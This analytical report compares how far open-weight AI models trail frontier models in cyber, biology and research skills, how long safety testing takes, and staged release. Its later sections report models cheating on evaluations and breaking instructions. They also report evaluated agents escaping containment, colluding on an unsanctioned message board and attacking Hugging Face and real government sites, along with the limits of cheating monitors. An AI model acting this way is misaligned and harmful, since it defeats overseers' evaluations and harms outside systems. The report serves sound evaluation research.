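Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement. If the early version that Anthropic's staff had from 24 February could already complete the range, the evaluation window was longer, at about five months.

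Twenty-three days is too short to train a copy, so OpenAI must already have been working towards similar abilities when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview depends on which version of Mythos Preview it is compared with. AISI's April results came from an early version, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4 percent success rate on AISI's hardest short tasks, slightly above the early version's 68.6 percent. In May, AISI reported that the stronger version had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three. The stronger version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten runs.

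CAISI's scores suggest that how long a lead lasts also depends on the skill. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 40.7 percent. OpenAI needed about three weeks to match Anthropic in capture-the-flag exercises but longer to match it at building exploits.

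A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came close to Mythos Preview on another test. CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, requires models to complete entire attack scenarios. Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was available by mid-July, so OpenAI took at most a little over three months to come within about two points on this test.

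### First success and reliable success

Kimi K3's single success ended the period in which only closed models could complete "The Last Ones". But a model that succeeds once in ten runs isn't as capable as one that succeeds six times. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each run, its chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that succeeds in only 5 percent of runs has a 40 percent chance of completing the range at least once in ten attempts. First successes can therefore come from unreliable models, and they depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

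Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95 percent confidence, one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and three in ten with a rate from 7 to 65 percent. So the counts alone can't show that Kimi K3 was less reliable than the early Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is better evidence, because every run contributes to it. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the early Mythos Preview 22, so by that measure Kimi K3 had not caught up after 100 days.

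If the milestone is completing six runs in ten, the lag was longer still. AISI reported that a closed model had reached this level in May, and Kimi K3 was far from it in July.

Whether a model's first success or its reliability matters more depends on the attacker's situation. A model with a success rate of 10 percent needs 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, while one with a rate of 60 percent needs three. Someone who attacks many poorly monitored networks can make 22 attempts, especially with a cheap model. For that attacker, the first success is the better guide to when the danger begins. On a well-monitored network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders, so reliability matters more.

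AISI also stops each range run after 100 million tokens, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. With a bigger token budget, a model might have completed the range earlier than these dates suggest.

### Have open-weight models matched the jump of April 2026?

Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks into the Cyber-ECI, a cyber version of its capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks test how well models build exploits. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

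As a rough forecast, open-weight models would reach Mythos Preview's level between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its announcement. This assumes they follow four to seven months behind the old trend for closed models, which would have reached that level in about November 2026.

Open-weight models have improved faster than that forecast assumes. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights only after two weeks of tests with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it runs on much less hardware. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison of it with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

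| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

The tie on CyberGym means little. Models have to trigger a crash using a description of a known flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that the leading models are already about as good at this as the benchmark can measure. Leading models have more room to improve on the other two tests, and GLM-5.3 was far behind on both.

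Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 could still be close to the older model. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent isn't comparable to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, because Z.ai pooled the best results from three rounds of each task, which raises the score. A safer comparison uses only Z.ai's own results, where GLM-5.3 scored 70 percent as high as Mythos 5. Seventy percent of Mythos Preview's score in CAISI's tests would be 40 percent, almost exactly what GPT-5.5 got. This crude calculation suggests that GLM-5.3 roughly matched GPT-5.5 at building exploits after four months but had not yet matched Mythos Preview.

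In April, Anthropic expected models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread. On 29 September, its researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that "those models have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for caution. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

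Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the Cyber-ECI. What this means for the April jump depends on the date one counts back from. Epoch AI wrote in its 23 October newsletter that the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from the newsletter gives late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives mid-January to mid-February, before either of them appeared.

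Cheating makes all these scores harder to interpret, because a tester who counts correct answers without checking how the model found them may credit it with skills it doesn't have. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model completed some multistage attacks, but in other tests it broke its instructions to get the right answers. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to open-weight models.

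On balance, a model that builds complete exploits on its own was available for the public to download by the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. That model was probably less reliable at the task than Mythos Preview. Matching Mythos Preview's full level of skill may take considerably longer than five months.

The lag may be shorter for finding flaws. The start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program with no hint of where to look. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this area were that it raised fewer false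 alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

### A harder range in December

The leading closed models had already advanced further. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a new range with stronger security. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker, so a model must find a way in that the range's designers didn't plan.

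AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The costs and times are medians.

| Model | Complete runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain a challenge for a lot longer. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every finished run within a single generation. When performance changes this sharply, the leader's first success and reliable success arrive together, so the two kinds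 of lag no longer differ for the leader. A follower that improves more gradually could still reach first success long before reliable success.

Other tests also show a large jump, though a less complete one. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on CyScenarioBench, about twice the rate of either GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos Preview. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

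AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't measure a lag for Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra existed by 28 September, when AISI published a different test of it. If an open-weight model matches it after the usual four to seven months, that would be between late January and late April 2027. The April jump is a reason to expect a later date, because open-weight models appear to have gained the same kind of ability before reaching its full strength.

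### Biology and chemistry

Few public estimates exist of how far followers trail in biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses).

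CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also show a difference in safeguards. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. The tests therefore provide some evidence of how easily people can get answers from GLM-5.2, but not of how useful those answers would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

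Open-weight models may have most of the textbook science knowledge of closed ones. On the science questions in GPQA, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and the closed Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83 percent. However, GPQA is now too easy to separate the best models, and neither test measures how well a model can help someone make a weapon.

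A match is harder to define in biology than in cyber. A computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. To know whether a model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, testers have to consider laboratory work, materials and the person's skills. Two models might score the same on written questions but differ in how well they help a novice whose experiment has failed.

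The lag for general models doesn't apply to specialised biology models, such as those that work with proteins. Their developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before release. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models, although further training may undo it. AISI also tested whether general coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. If they can, the lead in some biological tools will depend partly on how quickly followers catch up in programming.

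### AI research

Leads in autonomous AI research are hard to measure, partly because companies do much of this work in private. The closest substitutes are tests of long software tasks. Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, one of the few calculated from such tests.

CAISI's results suggest a longer lag. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6, which puts its lag in this kind of work at more than four months. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming.

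| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 89.6% |

GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark but 36 points behind on the private one. Neither benchmark tests research, which also involves choosing questions and judging results.

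A criminal can carry out a cyberattack with a downloaded model and modest equipment, but a model that can do AI research needs a lot of computing power to run experiments. For AI research, a rival company or government with a large computing cluster may therefore matter more as a follower than the first open-weight release.

### Can cyber figures stand in for the rest?

AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. Leads vary even within cyber, which is a good reason to take that caveat seriously. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on a cyber range, and GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far behind it on ExploitBench.

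Developers also choose which capabilities to catch up on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are training their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. Such training can work well because a program can check whether the model succeeded. Laboratory work in biology is harder to check, so a follower might need longer to match a practical skill there. It might need less time to match an ability that consists mainly of knowledge.

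There is a somewhat better case for applying the cyber figures to software tasks. The two skills overlap, and AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete doubled every 4.2 months, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber. But these rates describe only the leaders' progress, so they don't show that followers will be equally far behind in both fields. They also can't be used to estimate leads in biology or chemistry.

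## How long does dangerous-capability testing take?

In recent published cases, outside testers had between three working days and four weeks with a new frontier model before its release. That is short compared with the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models in cyber skills, but testers can answer only some of the questions about a dangerous model this way. In one trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, the lab work alone took eight weeks, and the results came out about six months later.

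### A two-week evaluation, day by day

METR published a log of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR can also see the model's reasoning, and sends OpenAI questions about its training and abilities |
| 7 November | METR gets a newer checkpoint |
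| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| 11 November | METR learns that the newer checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected its results and that it should ideally run the tests again |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report to review |
| 19 November | METR publishes the report |

METR collected all the data in its report after the warning about the bug, except for some results on the early checkpoint. It had two days before sending the preliminary version and one week in total before publication, so the two-week evaluation produced at most one week of usable runs on the final model.

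### The steps and their lengths

Before they start, testers often need more access than the public product gives them, because its safeguards can hide what the model can do. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions and let METR read the model's reasoning. But when organisations tested the public version of Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their questions and Anthropic's filters passed others to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Some testers also held back confidential questions because Anthropic keeps all prompts for 30 days.

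The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers write instructions, choose the software through which the model uses a computer, and decide how much text it may produce. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, although going beyond 5 million helped only modestly. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex software, which seemed to give worse results than METR's. That comparison was preliminary because technical problems prevented METR from running both on exactly the same tasks.

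Automated tasks are the easiest part of testing to speed up, because testers can run many copies of a model at once. GPT-6 Astra's completed attacks on AISI's Zero Energy range took a median of 42.6 hours. Eleven such runs would take about 20 days one after another, but about two days if run at the same time.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model or get past its safeguards. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent eight days assessing two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

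Human trials, which measure how much a model helps its users, can be short when the task is desk work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to make AI training software run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. In its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Neither trial shows whether someone could carry out laboratory work.

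Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial of whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do lab work. It randomly assigned 153 of them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. By the time Active Site published the results in February 2026, the developers had replaced the models it tested.

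The results then need analysis. METR searched 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating with an AI monitor, which flagged 27. METR's staff read all 27 and judged 14 to be real cases. Treating those 14 as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A larger project takes longer to write up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window and appeared nine weeks after that window closed.

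If the tests find a problem, the developer has to fix it and someone has to test the model again. Automated runs are quick to repeat. But if the model changed after a laboratory trial, testers would have to either repeat eight weeks of work or argue that the change doesn't matter.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

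*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models, based on what developers and testers disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, and miclchen checked only some of it against the original documents. The table shows part of the list and adds two later cases from METR's reports on Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

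| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
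| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for o3, while METR gives three weeks, perhaps because the system card counts only working days. Many developers don't disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical. A developer's own tests can also start much earlier. For example, OpenAI had outside experts testing versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

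More time and access improve the results. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. With too little time, a tester may reach no conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop.

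### From finished model to release

A developer's testing time is at most the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Companies rarely say when they finished a model, but other dates often show that a version existed by a certain day.

| Model | First dated sign of the model | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 218 days |
| o3 | Announcement of results, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
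| GPT-5 | METR's first checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Final checkpoint, 7 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide staff use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (partners only) | 42 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's report on the final checkpoint, 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's findings on an early version, 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 (system card) | 47 days |

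The release date for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, on the news page of Enterprise DNA, a training company. The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from METR, whose findings appeared with Anthropic's system card almost seven weeks after METR wrote them.

Only GPT-4's interval starts at the end of training. Some of the others are too short, because the model must have existed before METR received it or wrote about it. Others may be too long as a measure of testing time, because the developer was still changing the model. For example, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one whose scores it had announced in December. The 117 days therefore cover the time from that announcement to the release, and no single version of o3 was tested for that long.

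In its forecasts for OpenAI, METR assumed the company might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days before a release. It chose that figure before OpenAI shared any information on the subject. The dates above suggest that 60 days is reasonable, though GPT-4 and o3 took much longer.

### Official windows for testing

An executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days. It has three parts:

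1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), place the 30-day period before public release. The order itself places it before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer.

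An earlier draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted to reduce this to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the final version cut the period to 30 days.

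The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days (about four weeks) are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that assessing a substantially new system often requires at least that long.

| Proposal or rule | Calendar days | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Limit sought by some in the US industry | 14 | 10 |
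| European code, recommended minimum | 28 | 20 |
| US order, maximum | 30 | about 21 |
| Draft US order, maximum | 90 | about 64 |

The longest access period under the American order is about equal to the minimum the European code recommends. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, which is how long METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5. Ninety days would have covered Active Site's eight weeks of lab work, but not the analysis that followed. Of the ten outside tests in the table, only GPT-5's might have met the European minimum. METR received the first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release but spent three weeks on the evaluation.

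The European code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after an early search. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but sets no minimum time for testing.

### What the American order leaves out

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could raise serious concerns in biology or AI research without qualifying for government testing. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that developers keep control over when they release their models and that the government has no veto. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply.

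The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the agency helps set the threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and that there is no public definition of covered models or of criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. This would add time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

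*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies completed the scheme by its deadline. According to CBS News, the White House had still not published it as of 10 September, so outsiders could not check how the 30 days would be used.

Testing by several governments can take longer still if they take turns. If American agencies use their full 30 days before Britain's AISI can begin, and AISI then needs ten business days, testing takes about six weeks. Asking developers to let American agencies test first can therefore delay a release or, if the release date is fixed, leave AISI no time to test. Simultaneous testing avoids this but requires the developer to support two groups of testers at once.

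AISI is not guaranteed access to models before release. Anthropic let it test Claude Mythos 5 but withheld Mythos 5.1 until after release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What makes testing take longer

The best models can now do work that takes a skilled person several days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also found that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

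One reason is the human work needed to measure long tasks. To establish that a task takes people 27 hours, testers should have people do it. Having three people attempt each of ten such tasks would take 810 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. Testers often estimate the times instead. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. But these measurements don't depend on the model being tested, so testers can make them before it arrives.

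Models also usually match or beat the people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with humans is less useful for telling strong models apart. METR has therefore added tasks that require more judgment, but these take longer to mark because a program can't simply check the answer.

A second problem is saturation, which happens when the best models can do nearly every task in a test. Each remaining task then has a large effect on the result. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Saturation also makes the result depend more on choices in the analysis. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in early 2026, some recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less.

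When a model saturates a test, testers have to build new tasks, which can turn days of testing into months. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Even a new test can be out of date almost as soon as it is ready, as AISI found after working on Zero Energy for five months.

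Cheating adds further work and uncertainty. METR found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how one treats the attempts in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. To get one, testers have to find and fix the weaknesses in the tasks that let the model cheat, then run the tasks again. More runs of the same tasks would not have helped, since the model could have kept cheating.

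Developers also keep improving models during testing, so an early test can give false reassurance. AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, came from a weaker version than the one partners received. Testing only the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time before release.

Containment has become another source of delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring after an incident involving AISI's tests, according to eWeek. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal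 use* reported that models had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This makes accidents less likely, but testers who want to see how a model behaves online must now build convincing copies of websites and services. They also have to check that agents can't escape, which is harder with more capable agents. It is unclear how many days this work adds to a typical campaign.

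### What makes it shorter

Automation already saves a lot of time in running tests and searching the results. METR's staff had to read only 27 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs because an AI monitor had sorted them first. The monitor had caught 95 percent of known examples of cheating by other models. This screening works only as long as new models cheat in ways the monitor can recognise.

Designing good tests is harder to automate than running them. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, faster models and more computers can shorten the running of tests, which takes days, much more than the building of tests, which takes months.

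Testing can also start during training. The developer can run the same tasks on successive checkpoints and prepare for the final version if scores rise faster than expected. Outside testers can forecast progress so that they don't have to start again with every small improvement. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did this for OpenAI's models over the next six months, and its worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the forecast didn't cover, had already reached about 12 hours in February, and the upper end of its confidence interval was far beyond METR's worst case. When progress is this fast, a forecast may not stay useful for six months.

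Earlier results save the most time when a new model is only slightly better than one that testers already understand. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5's biological capabilities partly by comparing them with those of Mythos 5.1, which were only modestly different. Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's higher threshold. Anthropic referred to an August report for its overall judgment of misalignment risk.

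Small differences can add up, however. If each model is 10 percent better than the last, the seventh new model is almost twice as good as the original (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though each differs little from the one before. Developers therefore need to repeat the full tests from time to time.

METR also saved time on Mythos 5.1 by using its own tests only to supplement information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Two weeks is far too little time to run that many benchmarks independently and study the results. But if the company's tests have a flaw, an assessment based on them will probably have it too.

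### What weeks can and can't settle

The cases above suggest roughly how long it takes to answer different questions. These estimates apply if the necessary tests and staff are ready when the model arrives, except where the table lists different conditions.

| Question about a new model | Rough time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can it complete an existing cyber range? | Days | Cheating and too few runs |
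| Is its progress in line with the recent trend? | 2 to 4 weeks | Reliance on the developer's data |
| Can experts get past its safeguards? | Days to weeks | A failure to find a way doesn't prove there is none |
| What is the most it can do? | Months if existing tests are too easy | Building harder tasks |
| Does it help beginners in a laboratory? | 2 months, plus preparation and analysis | Slow physical work and small samples |
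| How much does it speed up a company's research? | 1 to 3 months | Access to confidential evidence |

Short tests are better at comparing models than at measuring them exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that counting failed attempts by people raised the estimated time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A few weeks of testing can therefore show fairly reliably that a model does not depart greatly from the trend, but not whether it has crossed an exact threshold.

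Questions about a whole company take longer to answer and require inside access. METR's second long exercise ran from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so more time would not have helped readers check METR's conclusions.

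Some questions can't be answered by testing before release, however long the tests last. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says that telling which is true requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

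In biology, the most relevant trials are slow compared with AI progress. Active Site's results appeared about eight months after its trial began. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow more than fourfold in that time (2^(8/3.6) ≈ 4.7). Today's best model would therefore be well behind the frontier by the time results from a trial of it came out.

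Developers have to decide on safeguards before such trials can finish. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In Fable 5.1's system card, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about that model "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had already built for Fable 5. A company that controls access to its model can add precautions while a question is still open and relax them later. Publishing the weights removes that option, so a company that plans to do so has more reason to wait for the slow tests.

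## What can staged release achieve before others catch up?

A developer that still has doubts about a model can release it in stages, starting with a weaker version or a few trusted users and widening access over weeks or months. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In both cases, another group released a similar model before the developer had finished its staged release.

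### What the stages are for

Developers use part of the time between stages to learn about misuse. Tests can show that a model can write convincing propaganda, but not whether anyone will use it that way. With a limited number of users, the developer can watch what people try, find which safeguards fail and fix them before the public release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval for this work, and that substantial research on a system's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

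Staging can also give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. The choice of first users matters a great deal here, because only the people who maintain important systems can repair them.

After a cautious first stage, a developer can also withdraw a closed model or narrow access to it. A developer that publishes weights in stages can't take back those it has already released, but it can still decide not to publish the next, more capable version.

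Staged release doesn't work if the model's weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### GPT-2: nine months, four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one because it feared that people would use the full model maliciously, to produce large quantities of deceptive, biased or abusive text.

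| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

OpenAI did not announce this schedule at the start. According to MIT Technology Review, the company began calling its approach a "staged release" only in May.

Between releases, four universities studied the model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of articles the model generated out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size version 6.72, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more willing to publish the full model. An advantage of releasing smaller versions of a model first is that each one gives some idea of how much risk the next will add.

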